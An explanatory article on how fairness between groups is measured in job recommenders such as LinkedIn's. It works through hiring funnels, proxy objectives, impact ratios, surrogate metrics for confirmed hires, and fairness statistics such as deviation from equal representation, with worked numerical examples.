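# Measuring fairness in job recommenders by who gets hired

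## How job platforms rank, and how group gaps in hiring are measured

A job recommender selects and ranks vacancies for a job seeker, or candidates for a recruiter. LinkedIn, Indeed, CareerBuilder and public employment services in several European countries use them. These sites list far more vacancies than anyone can read, so the ranking strongly affects which ones a job seeker considers. When the ranking works better for one group than another, such as for men than for women, the difference may affect who finds work.

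A person sees a vacancy, opens it, applies, and may then be shortlisted, receive an offer and accept it. This sequence is called the hiring funnel, and people drop out at every step. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report on hiring software, describes hiring as an accumulation of small decisions, many of them made before anyone applies. Job platforms mostly train their systems to predict the early steps, although the result they say they want comes at the end. A recommender can be fair to two groups at one step and unfair at another, so any assessment of its fairness has to specify the step.

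### Two directions of recommendation

Job platforms recommend vacancies to job seekers and candidates to recruiters, who type in a search or post a job and get back a ranked list of people. The two tasks use many of the same techniques. Unlike a film recommendation, a job match needs both sides to agree. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in their review of recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, that a candidate may want a job without being qualified for it, and an employer may want a candidate who would never accept. Each vacancy also has a limited number of places, so a platform that sends many applicants to the same one may get more clicks while lowering each applicant's chance of being hired.

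LinkedIn's engineers faced the two-sided problem early, when ranking candidates for recruiters. In *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*, Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018) ranked candidates by mutual interest, based on whether a recruiter would message a candidate and whether the candidate would reply positively. They considered the likelihood that the candidate would get and accept an offer a better measure, but didn't use it because the data may be missing or arrive late. Systems that recommend jobs to seekers involve the same compromise.

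### How the list gets its order

*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024), a paper from LinkedIn, describes the three-stage pipeline that most large platforms use in some form.

In the first stage, retrieval, a fast and fairly crude method cuts millions of vacancies down to hundreds or thousands that might suit the person. The next stage is engagement prediction, in which separate models estimate the probability that the person will view, click on or apply to each remaining vacancy. Finally, the system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each vacancy and sorts the vacancies by their totals.

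The choice of weights can change which vacancy ranks first. Suppose vacancy X has a 12% chance of a click and a 1% chance of an application, while vacancy Y has 6% and 3%. With equal weights, X scores 0.13 and Y scores 0.09, so X ranks first. If an application counts five times as much as a click, X scores 0.17 and Y scores 0.21, so Y ranks first. Neither score includes anything about the employer. If X's employer hires one applicant in ten and Y's hires one in a hundred, a person who sees X is over three times as likely to get the job as a person who sees Y (0.1% against 0.03%), regardless of the weights.

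*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps the same outline but changes the components. Retrieval picks the best 1,000 results, and a small language model re-ranks the top 250. At busy times the average depth falls to 130, so a vacancy that retrieval placed 200th may not be re-ranked. For job search, this one model replaces the separate ones and predicts six things, none of which is a hire: relevance to the query, as graded by a larger language model, click, application, dismissal, shortlisting (by the seeker, before applying) and a label the paper calls "badfit". The paper gives weights of 0.4 each for clicks and applications and 0.2 for the other three actions together, but these control how much the model learns from each kind of action during training and do not set the order of results on the screen.

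LinkedIn does use data on hires in one part of its pipeline. *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan and colleagues, 2024) describes separate flows for paid and unpaid listings. Employers who pay for a listing want qualified applicants, so retrieval for these listings uses links between member profiles and jobs that the team learned from "confirmed hires", which LinkedIn infers from activity on its platform. For unpaid listings, the goal is engagement from job seekers, measured by applications.

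### Why the models learn from clicks and applications

Clicks and applications are proxy objectives, which are measurable quantities that a system learns from in place of the result its owners want. Hsu and colleagues call the confirmed hire rate the ultimate goal of job recommendation and acknowledge that the short-term predictions are misaligned with it. There are still good reasons to use these proxies.

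Applications are much rarer than clicks, and hires are far rarer again. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* that applications at LinkedIn are 16 times rarer than skips or clicks. They still trained on applications, arguing that people weigh their qualifications and career plans before applying, whereas a click may show only passing interest. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) measured hires as well in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, which reports two randomised trials with the French public employment service. In the 2022 trial, job seekers clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies recommended by the service's preference-based ranking and applied to 0.45%. Across all the rankings in that trial, 189,470 recommendations led to three recorded hires. The 2023 trial recorded a much higher rate under a preference-based ranking,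 0.42 hires per 1,000 recommendations, or about one in 2,400.

Hires also take longer to observe than clicks, which arrive within seconds. A typical US employer takes six weeks to fill a post, by Rieke and Bogen's figure, and by then the vacancy that the model might have learned about has closed. Many hires happen in an employer's office or through another website, where the platform cannot record them. Public employment services can track hires better because they hold administrative records, and researchers working with the Danish, Dutch and French services have tested recommenders that target hires. The commercial systems that Bied and colleagues tabulate target clicks, applications and saved vacancies.

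Money also influences ranking. Employers pay LinkedIn for each click on a promoted job, so a click brings in revenue even though it is a weak sign of a future hire. For unpaid listings, LinkedIn's stated aim is to attract and keep job seekers.

Some teams measure success by outcomes closer to a hire than clicks are. Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LiRank*, trained LinkedIn's job-ranking models to predict clicks and applications, then judged them in live tests by the number of qualified applications, which rose by 1.76%. This measure doesn't cover what employers did with the applications.

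Training on behaviour also makes missing applications hard to interpret, which matters as much for fairness as for accuracy. Zhao and Wei note that a person may not have applied because they never saw the vacancy, had no interest in it, expected a rejection or were unsuitable. The log doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are missing for people who never had the chance to produce them. Training the recommender to predict hires instead doesn't solve this problem, since nobody can be hired for a job they never saw.

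### The funnel as a product

The chance that a person who is shown a vacancy ends up in the job breaks into steps:

P(hire) = P(click) × P(apply given click) × P(hire given apply)

Bied and colleagues use a shorter version with two factors, the probability of applying and the probability of a hire given an application. The last factor can be split into shortlist, offer and acceptance. The identity is exact as long as nobody skips a step. It fails when someone reads a vacancy on the platform and then telephones the employer, or when a recruiter hires a person who never applied.

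The product on the left is a hire rate, which is the number of hires divided by a base. Here the base is people shown the vacancy, but it could also be people who clicked or applications sent, so a hire rate means little unless its base is stated. In the French figures, for example, each participant saw ten vacancies, so 0.42 hires per 1,000 recommendations is about four hires per 1,000 participants.

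Two statistics compare groups. The gap is one group's rate minus the other's, in percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so 1.0 means equality and 0.5 means the worse-off group succeeds half as often. Discrimination law uses similar ratios and has its own thresholds.

Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and each person is shown one vacancy. In group A, 10% click, 20% of those who click apply, and employers hire 5% of the applicants. In the first version of group B, people click and apply at the same rates as in A, but employers hire only 2.5% of the applicants. In the second version, fewer people click (8%), a larger share of those who click apply (25%), and employers hire 5% of the applicants.

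| | Group A | Group B, first case | Group B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown a vacancy | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Applied | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hired | 10 | 5 | 10 |

An auditor who had only click data would pass the first case, where the click ratio is 1.0, even though B gets half as many jobs. The same auditor would worry about the second case, where the click ratio is 0.8 but hires are equal.

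The ratios at each step multiply to give the hire ratio, just as the probabilities multiply. If each ratio is B's rate divided by A's, the first case gives 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.8 × 1.25 × 1.0 = 1.0. A later step can therefore cancel an earlier shortfall or make it larger. For example, three steps at 0.8 each give a hire ratio of about 0.51.

The base changes the verdict as well, even when hires are the only outcome anyone counts.

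| Hires divided by | First case: gap | First case: impact ratio | Second case: gap | Second case: impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shown | 0.05 points | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| People who clicked | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.25 points | 0.8, with A behind |
| Applications | 2.5 points | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the ratio stays the same while the gap grows fiftyfold, from one that looks negligible to one that looks serious, although the shortfall is five hires throughout. In the second case, counting hires per click makes A the disadvantaged group, because more of A's clicks didn't lead to a hire.

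Every row also starts from people who were shown something, so it cannot measure unequal exposure, meaning unequal chances of being seen or of seeing. If a platform has 10,000 registered members in each group and shows a vacancy to all of A but only half of B, and both groups then behave alike and meet the same employers, the hire ratio is 1.0 per person shown but 0.5 per registered member.

Hire rates are noisy because hires are rare. Even if the two groups had identical true hire rates, 15 hires would split ten to five or more unevenly about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.8 at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly 3,200 people per group when comparing click rates, with A's at 10%, and about 350,000 per group when comparing hire rates, with A's at 0.1%. Much of the appeal of early-stage fairness measures is that they need smaller samples.

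### Four sources of a gap

Go back to the first case, where B's applicants succeed half as often. At least four stories fit the numbers.

The recommender may have shown B different vacancies from A. If A's list held jobs with 20 applicants for each post and B's held jobs with 40, A's success rate would be 5% and B's 2.5%, even if every employer hired at random. The gap would appear at hiring, but the recommendations would have caused it. Equal click rates would not reveal this, because they measure how often people clicked, not which jobs they clicked on. People also click partly because of where a vacancy appears in the list. When Borisyuk and colleagues gave their search model the rank at which a vacancy would appear, its accuracy at predicting clicks rose from 0.67 to 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

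The two groups may also have seen the same list and chosen differently from it. Perhaps more of B's members wanted work close to home, or applied for popular jobs they were unlikely to get. Hsu and colleagues allow that people with the same background may respond differently to the same posting depending on their group.

In the third story, B's applicants less often have what the job requires, such as a licence or some years in the trade. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) explains how such differences persist. Employers treat previous experience as a main sign of suitability, and men and women already work in different industries, so past segregation leaves some applicants without the experience employers look for.

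Finally, employers may have turned down B's applicants when they would have taken equally qualified people from A. There is strong evidence that this happens. In correspondence studies, researchers send out applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group. Fabris and colleagues cite well-known studies in which Black applicants heard back less often than matching white applicants.

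These explanations call for different remedies, by the platform if the first is right and by employers if the last is. Funnel counts alone can't distinguish them. Randomly assigning people to different rankings, as the French trials did, measures the effect of the ranking itself. Sending employers matched applications isolates the effect of their decisions. Neither method reveals much about where preferences or qualifications came from.

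The sources also reinforce one another. In the job-search model that Bied and colleagues build, a person applies only if the job is worth more to them than a threshold. One term in that threshold is the burden of applying and being rejected, divided by the chance of success. If that chance falls from 5% to 2.5%, the term doubles. So people who know that employers treat their group badly will rationally apply less, and in the data the discrimination will look like a lack of interest. Their estimates from the trials support this mechanism, since predicted hiring chances helped to explain who applied. A recommender trained on those applications would then learn to show the group fewer such jobs. Click and application logs alone are therefore weak evidence that a group prefers other work.

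### Equal hire rates and fair treatment

Groups can be hired at equal rates even when a platform or an employer reached its decisions unfairly, and a fair decision process can still produce unequal rates.

The survey *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023) gives two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the outcome to be independent of group, so a young man and an older woman must have the same chance of appearing on a recruiter's list. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who qualify for the job.

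The second case from the table satisfies demographic parity in hiring, with ten hires out of 10,000 in each group and a hire ratio of 1.0. But if 80 of A's 200 applicants met the requirements, 160 of B's did, and employers hired only from among them, a qualified applicant had a 12.5% chance of being hired in A and a 6.25% chance in B. In the first case, A had ten hires and B had five. If 160 applicants were qualified in A and 80 in B, and employers again hired only qualified applicants, 6.25% of them were hired in each group, so employers may have treated every applicant alike even though the groups' overall hire rates were unequal.

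Even equal opportunity can hold on average while individual employers discriminate. Most of the field experiments that Fabris and colleagues review found discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones. Pooling the two kinds of job can partly cancel these effects, so the overall ratio can look acceptable even though many people faced discrimination.

Deciding who is "qualified" can also introduce bias, because the usual evidence is past job titles and past managers' ratings. If those reflect past discrimination, a test that conditions on them will count some of its effects as fair. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring qualifications, which may be one reason the survey found it to be the most common definition for both directions of recommendation. For job seekers, researchers typically apply it to the recommended list, for example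 by checking whether men and women see jobs with similar average salaries. This measures exposure, which can be perfectly equal in either of the two cases above.

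## LinkedIn's confirmed hires: counting and predicting a late outcome

LinkedIn has no access to employers' payrolls, so it infers hires from what members do on its site. Shen and colleagues define a confirmed hire as a member who moved to a new company by applying for a job on LinkedIn. According to Ask The Headhunter, a recruitment blog critical of LinkedIn, the company counts a hire when a member applies for a job on the site and later updates their profile to show that they work for that employer.

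This rule leaves out many real hires. It doesn't count a nurse who never updates their profile, a driver who saw the vacancy on LinkedIn and phoned the depot, or someone who moved to a better job within the same company. It can also include hires that didn't come through LinkedIn. If a member applies on LinkedIn, hears nothing, and joins the same firm six months later through a former colleague, the record may look the same as one for a hire made through LinkedIn.

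The wait depends first on the employer and then on the member. Yeung, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) put it at "a number of months" in *Predicting Successful Outcomes*, a patent application assigned to LinkedIn's parent company, Microsoft. They add that outcomes taken from surveys and profile changes can be incomplete, biased or inaccurate. Patent applicants have a reason to stress the faults of existing methods, but this criticism applies to LinkedIn's definition of a confirmed hire.

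It is hard to work out from public figures how often an application ends in a confirmed hire. Shen and colleagues had 457,000 confirmed-hire records from one month. Their separate training set for unpaid listings, also covering a month, held 135 million clicks and 12 million applications. Dividing applications by hires gives one hire for every 26 applications. The blog Ask The Headhunter divides two widely repeated figures, seven hires and 9,000 applications a minute, to get a success rate of 0.078%, or about one in 1,300. It also complains that nobody can trace how LinkedIn arrived at the figure of seven hires. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 50, probably because the training set held only some of the site's applications. Neither is safe to use as LinkedIn's hire rate.

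### False gaps from uneven recording

Suppose employers hire ten people from group A and ten from group B. If 80% of A's new hires update their profiles and only 60% of B's do, LinkedIn records eight hires from A and six from B. The recorded impact ratio is 0.75, although the groups did equally well. The recorded ratio equals the true ratio times the ratio of B's update rate to A's, so uneven updating can create, hide or exaggerate a gap.

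| | A: true hires, share recorded | B: true hires, share recorded | Recorded hires, A and B | True ratio, B to A | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap created | 10, 80% | 10, 60% | 8 and 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Gap hidden | 40, 60% | 30, 80% | 24 and 24 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Gap exaggerated | 10, 80% | 5, 60% | 8 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Recording rates could easily differ in practice. A consultant who finds clients on LinkedIn has a good reason to keep a profile current, while a warehouse worker may open the app only when out of work. Men and women do these jobs in different proportions, so their recording rates may differ too. An auditor who knew both rates could divide the recorded hires by them to recover the actual ten and ten, but learning the rates takes an outside source, such as a survey of applicants or a public agency's hiring records. A bigger sample doesn't reduce the bias, which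 is the same in a million hires as in 20.

The same error can affect training. When Shen and colleagues learn links between members and jobs from confirmed hires, they discard any link that occurs fewer than three times or has more failures than hires. A link might connect machine-learning engineers to vacancies for language-processing engineers, for example. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs of member and job on a link actually ended in a hire, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. If 80% of hires are recorded, the data contain 56 hires and 44 apparent failures, so the system keeps the link. If 60% are recorded, the data contain 42 hires and 58 apparent failures, so the system drops it. People in the occupation with the 60% recording rate could then miss suitable paid listings because earlier members like them didn't edit their profiles.

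This problem affects experiments less. In an A/B test, LinkedIn randomly assigns members to an old or a new version of the site and compares the results. If a group's recording rate is the same for both versions, it cancels out when calculating the percentage change in recorded hires. The rate no longer cancels out if the new version brings people back to the site more often. For example, if reminders raise the share of new hires who update their profiles from 60% to 66%, recorded hires rise by 10% with no change in actual hires.

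### How many people a test needs

Even perfect records would leave the problem that hires are rare. The sample sizes in the previous section, 3,200 people per group for clicks and 350,000 for hires, come from a standard approximation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true rates, which are 10% and 8% for clicks and 0.10% and 0.08% for hires. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The denominator is 10,000 times smaller for hires than for clicks, while the numerator is only about 90 times smaller. If LinkedIn recorded 60% of hires in both groups, the requirement for hires would grow to about 590,000.

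Product experiments usually look for much smaller differences. Liu and colleagues reported a 1.5% rise in applications from their new matching system. To detect a 1.5% rise in hires from a base rate of 0.1%, LinkedIn would need about 70 million people in each arm. Shen and colleagues put its weekly job seekers at a little over 65 million in total. Following each member for months would raise the base rate, but even at 1% the test would need about seven million people per arm.

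Some changes are large enough to show up in confirmed hires. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn details AI tool that better matches jobs to candidates* relays the company's report of a "site-wide lift" in confirmed hires from a personalised matching model, without giving its size. More often, LinkedIn's engineers report a measure that is available earlier. When Shen and colleagues tested the retrieval system they had trained on confirmed hires, their headline result was a 15% increase in the share of employers' advertising budgets that the system spent, with engagement unchanged.

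Liu and colleagues counted a job search as successful if the person applied, saved a job or set up an alert. In a 12-week test of one product aimed at paying members, they measured how often applicants heard back from recruiters. Hearing back is closer to a hire and, unlike those actions, depends on the employer.

### Predicting hires before they happen

A surrogate metric is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics* (Duan, Ba and Zhang, 2021) presents a case study of predicted confirmed hire, a surrogate metric that LinkedIn developed for its job marketplace. According to Ask The Headhunter, its inputs include recruiters' messages, saved jobs and interview requests.

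Two patent documents describe in more detail how to make this kind of prediction. A patent covers what its owner might build, so the site may work differently.

Yeung and colleagues first label old vacancies as filled or unfilled. A vacancy counts as filled if an applicant's profile later shows the job, if the person who posted it confirms a hire, or if the applicant or poster reports one in a survey. It can count as unfilled if it stays open too long, if the poster closes it and reports no hire, or if no applicant's profile ever shows the job, a rule that counts missing data as a failure to hire.

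The model then uses the employer's early behaviour, including how many applicants the employer messaged, how many résumés and profiles it opened, and how many qualified and unqualified applicants it ignored. One test of "qualified" is a match on at least three of seniority, function, industry and country. In one version, only the strongest kind of contact counts, so if the employer messaged five applicants and viewed three profiles, the model receives five for messages and zero for profile views. Another option gives more weight to actions soon after the vacancy appears.

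The model uses these counts and facts about the job, such as its location and salary, to estimate the probability that the vacancy ends in a hire. LinkedIn can then compare the two arms of an experiment by how many vacancies score above a threshold, without waiting for members to update their profiles. The inventors also propose using the scores to recommend advertising budgets to employers, which gives LinkedIn a commercial interest in the prediction.

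Liang, Saxena and Phan (2021), in *Job applicant probability of confirmed hire*, describe a model that gives each applicant a quality score, learned partly from recruiters' past actions. An email from a recruiter or a "good fit" label raises the score, and "not a fit" lowers it. The system then adds up the scores for each vacancy, giving high scorers extra weight, and converts the total into a probability of a confirmed hire, taking account of the employer's size and how people applied.

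Both recipes predict whether a vacancy fills, regardless of whether a woman or a man fills it, so neither produces a hire rate for women or for men. To compare groups, an analyst would have to divide each predicted hire among the applicants. The obvious way is to use the quality scores, which depend on recruiters' preferences. If recruiters label equally able women "not a fit" more often, women's scores will fall. The resulting prediction of who gets hired could be accurate, but it would still be wrong to attribute the gap between women and men to quality.

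### Why an ordinary test declares too many winners

Duan and colleagues warn that a regular A/B test on a surrogate tends to have a high false positive rate, because the surrogate rarely predicts the real outcome perfectly. The version with more predicted hires may not lead to more confirmed hires, so the researchers adjust the comparison before deciding which version is better.

Some invented numbers show why an adjustment is necessary and what a simple one does. A new ranking raises predicted hires by 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, and an ordinary test calls that a clear success (p = 0.01). Now suppose that in past experiments the effect on predicted hires missed the eventual effect on confirmed hires by about 0.6 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Combining the two sources of error gives

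√(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.72

The estimate is then only 1.4 standard errors above zero (p = 0.17), and the success is no longer convincing.

Without the correction, a ranking with no effect on confirmed hires would produce a significant result about 28% of the time instead of 5%. Larger samples make this worse because the standard error shrinks but the mismatch doesn't. With 16 times as many members, the standard error falls to 0.1, the mismatch stays at 0.6, and the uncorrected test gives a false positive about 75% of the time. A company with LinkedIn's traffic is therefore especially likely to mistake an error in its predictor for a real improvement.

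Estimating the 0.6 for this correction requires letting a good number of experiments run until the confirmed hires come in. The correction also does nothing about uneven recording, because it uses confirmed hires as the truth.

### The surrogate assumption, group by group

There is an exact condition for trusting a surrogate. The change under test must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Once an analyst knows a person's surrogate values S and background characteristics X, learning which version of the site that person used, W, must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome Y:

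P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

If this holds, analysts can combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, which is the final outcome predicted from those measurements. The effect on the index then estimates the effect on the outcome. The method also requires random assignment, or something equivalent, and the link between S and Y must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to train the predictor.

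A one-click application button could easily break the condition. Say that 200 applications used to produce ten hires, a rate of 5%, and that the button brings in 40 more applications from people less suited to the jobs, of which 1% lead to hires. A predictor based on application counts would give 240 × 5% = 12 hires, but the actual number would be 10 + 40 × 1% = 10.4.

Group comparisons can be wrong even when the predicted total is correct. In the first worked case from the previous section, groups A and B each sent 200 applications, and employers hired ten people from A and five from B. A predictor that uses only applications applies the pooled hiring rate of 3.75% (15 in 400) to both groups, so it predicts 7.5 hires for each. The predicted total of 15 is correct, but the predicted impact ratio is 1.0 when the true ratio is 0.5.

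Adding employers' behaviour helps only if the groups differ at a stage the predictor covers. If employers message 40 of A's applicants and 20 of B's, then hire a quarter of the people they message, a predictor based on messages correctly predicts 10 hires for A and 5 for B. If they message 40 from each group and reject more of B's at interview, it again predicts 7.5 for each. Giving the model each applicant's group would fix the averages, but only once each group had enough hires to estimate a separate rate. Checking calibration by group, meaning whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in each one, also requires waiting for those hires, which the predictor was meant to avoid.

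*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), which studies surrogates in other industries, considers a company that must decide before any outcome from its current experiment has arrived. The company has to train its predictor on an earlier cohort, which requires comparable people, similar treatments with similar effects on the surrogate, and a stable relationship between surrogate and outcome. That relationship is unlikely to be stable in hiring, because a recruiter's message probably leads to a hire more often when employers are short of applicants than in a slump.

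The same paper requires an outcome that exists for everyone in the experiment, with people who did not convert counted as zero. Hires per member meets this requirement, but hires per application is defined only for members who apply. A new ranking changes who applies, so the applicants in the two arms are not comparable even though the members are.

Surrogates can work well under better conditions. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a test at Netflix covering 1,098 arms of 200 experiments, in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with outcomes at 63 days. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five recommended launches was a mistake judged by the 63-day outcomes. Netflix can directly observe whether its subscribers watch and whether they cancel, so surrogates would probably do worse on a hiring platform. *PROXIMA* itself proposes a way to score a proxy's reliability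 and search for segments of users where it fails. Checking segments by gender could catch the error of predicting 7.5 hires for each group, provided true hires eventually appeared in the data at similar rates for both.

### Deviation from equal representation

LinkedIn also wanted to know when an experiment widened the gap between groups, on any metric. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, introduced a statistic for this called deviation from equal representation (DER). For k groups with average outcomes μ₁ to μₖ, it is

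DER = k/(k − 1) × Σᵢ (μᵢ / Σⱼμⱼ − 1/k)²

The formula turns each group's average into a share of the sum of all the averages, then squares the distance between that share and an equal one. The factor in front makes the result 0 when all averages are equal and 1 when only one group has any of the outcome. With two groups it simplifies to

DER = [(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)]²

Friedberg and colleagues give the example of a LinkedIn where women are 80% of members but 50% of confirmed hires. With 100 members and 100 hires, counted over a period long enough for one person to be hired several times, women average 0.625 hires each (50/80) and men average 2.5 (50/20), so the even split of hires is not fair relative to membership. DER is ((2.5 − 0.625) / (2.5 + 0.625))², or 0.36, and the impact ratio is 0.25. Squaring makes moderate gaps look small, so an impact ratio of 0.5 gives a DER of 0.11, and a ratio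 of 0.8 gives only 0.012.

Squaring also removes the sign, so DER would still be 0.36 if men and women swapped places. DER can also fall without anyone being better off, as variations on the example show.

| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Total hires | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.625 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Men's rate halves | 0.625 | 1.25 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Both rates fall | 0.5 | 1.0 | 60 | 0.11 |
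| 20 more hires, 11 of them women | 0.76 | 2.95 | 120 | 0.35 |

In the third row, everyone is worse off, yet DER improves by more than two thirds. The last row shows the kind of change Friedberg and colleagues wanted to credit, in which women's share of hires rises even though men gain more per person. DER falls slightly, while the gap between the two rates grows from 1.88 to 2.19. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether one cares about the ratio or the difference. Levelling down becomes a practical risk when engineers tune ranking weights to lower DER, as they do in a later LinkedIn framework.

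Small samples push DER upwards, because chance differences in either direction increase it. With two groups of equal size, identical true hire rates and 20 hires between them, DER averages about 0.05, four times its value for a true impact ratio of 0.8. Friedberg and colleagues derive a normal approximation for the sampling error, but its variance shrinks to zero as the groups approach equality, so it is least reliable there. They checked it against resampling methods on real experiments. The variance estimates differed by a factor of up to 2.5 in an experiment with 40,000 members, which is small for LinkedIn, and agreed more closely in larger experiments.

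### What LinkedIn's monitoring has measured

At the time of that paper, LinkedIn ran hundreds of A/B tests a day. An internal platform called Every Member calculated DER for many of them, on metrics such as job applications, invitations and messages, and alerted staff to extreme results. To limit false alarms, it divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Friedberg and colleagues simulated batches of 1,000 experiments in which 5% had a real group-specific effect. The alerts found 74% of these effects, with no false discoveries. Directly comparing the groups' percentage gains gave a false discovery rate of 81%.

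The simulated data imitated metrics such as weekly visits, which are far more common than hires. A threshold that strict would require much larger samples for rare outcomes. With 1,000 comparisons, an auditor trying to tell a 0.10% hire rate from a 0.08% one would need about 1.1 million people per group instead of 350,000.

The paper's case study is a 2021 programme of more than 100 experiments aimed at getting members to visit more often. LinkedIn excluded 2% of members from every experiment for comparison. In late October and early November, the programme had increased job views and page views, but it had also moved men and women further from parity, which triggered an alert from the system. By January 2022, the gains in views were larger and the effect on parity had faded, though estimates of that effect were still negative.

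Friedberg and colleagues then searched 15 member characteristics for groups that had responded differently. The clearest difference was among dormant members, where the programme led men to visit more and women to visit less. Active men and women responded about equally.

The case study's metrics were job views, page views and sessions. It has no data on confirmed hires, although the paper uses them in its opening example. The returning men may only have browsed, in which case the women lost little. But if the men applied early for jobs that dormant women would have wanted, the gap in hires could be larger than the gap in visits.

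An earlier LinkedIn method doesn't need groups at all. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, applied the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income distributions, to members' activity:

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄

Here xᵢ is one member's total of something such as visits, x̄ is the average, and ε measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is 0 when every member has the same total. If a new feature raises the index by 0.01, a person with that ε would rather give up 1% of all visits than launch the feature. To find someone's ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe a site with a million weekly visits, 95% of them from half the members. They then ask how many visits the person would give up to bring that share down to 70%.

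The index can reveal gaps that nobody thought to monitor, such as the one between members with strong and weak professional networks. Saint-Jacques and colleagues analysed thousands of experiments and found that changes with no average effect often helped some members and hurt others.

Their main example is Instant Job Notifications, which alerted active job seekers within minutes of a new posting. It reduced inequality in engagement and applications, and raised both the number of applications and the chance that an employer interacted with each one. Engagement rose by 6.72% among members with weak networks and 2.66% among those with strong ones, but the team multiplied its published figures by a random number for confidentiality. If the same number scaled both, only their ratio, about 2.5, is accurate. The team suggests that people with weak networks were less likely to hear about such jobs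 from contacts, and that some people, including women, hold back when a vacancy already has many applicants.

This example comes closer to hiring than the 2021 programme does because it includes the employer's response. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes how what appears to be the same feature, there called InstaJob, scores each pairing of member and job by predicting whether the member will apply and how much attention recruiters would give the application. Neither the model's objective nor the published results extend to interviews or hires.

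Applying the Atkinson index to hires would still not measure fairness in who gets hired. Let xᵢ be 1 for a member who got a job and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the share who got one. With ε at 0.5, the formula reduces to A = 1 − p. Measured inequality then falls whenever more members get jobs, whoever they are, so an experiment that gave every additional job to men would count as an improvement.

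## LinkedIn's system-level framework: fair models, unequal results

LinkedIn used DER to detect experiments that widened gaps between groups. Hsu and colleagues proposed using it to decide how a platform ranks jobs. They argue that fairness research mostly checks one model at a time, but the jobs a person sees depend on retrieval, several models and the ranking weights together. Each model can pass its own fairness test while the combination serves one group much worse. They also cite regulations such as the EU AI Act, which emphasize this system-level view.

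### How the framework measures what a group gets

The framework reduces recommendation to choosing one job. For a person with features x, the system shows the retrieved job j that has the highest weighted sum of predictions:

score(x, j) = w₁ × s₁(x, j) + … + wₖ × sₖ(x, j)

Each s is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the platform's weight on it.

Groups have weights too, which express how much their members value each action. A group's utility is the average value of what its members do with the job they see, using the group's own weights:

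U(g) = average over group g of [w₁(g) × Y₁ + … + wₖ(g) × Yₖ]

Y is 1 if the person takes the action and 0 if not. If a group values clicks at 0.2 and applications at 0.8, a member who only clicks adds 0.2 to the total, and one who clicks and applies adds 1.0. The framework compares these utilities across groups.

A lemma shows that if the models are calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities match how often people click and apply, then ranking by a group's own weights gives that group the highest utility available from the retrieved jobs. This is because a job's score under those weights equals the utility the group can expect from it. If the platform ranks by other weights, calibration doesn't guarantee a good result.

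### Two calibrated models and a minority with different priorities

Suppose a site has two jobs and two models, one for clicks and one for applications. People can apply straight from the list, so a job can get more applications than clicks. The majority weights clicks at 0.8 and applications at 0.2, and the minority does the reverse.

| | Probability of a click | Probability of an application | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
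|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

If the site ranks by the majority's weights, everyone sees job 1. The majority gets 0.42 and the minority gets 0.18, although job 2 would have given the minority 0.28. Both models are accurate for both groups, so an auditor who tested each model separately would find nothing wrong.

In this example, the site would also have trouble noticing its mistake. Members of both groups click on job 1 half the time and apply to it a tenth of the time. They differ only in what they value, so no amount of click and application data would reveal the difference. The site would have to find out some other way, perhaps by asking people, and the answer would have to be fairly accurate. Job 2 becomes the better option for the minority only when the minority's weight on applications exceeds 0.6. If a survey put that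 weight at 0.5 when it was really 0.8, the site would go on showing job 1.

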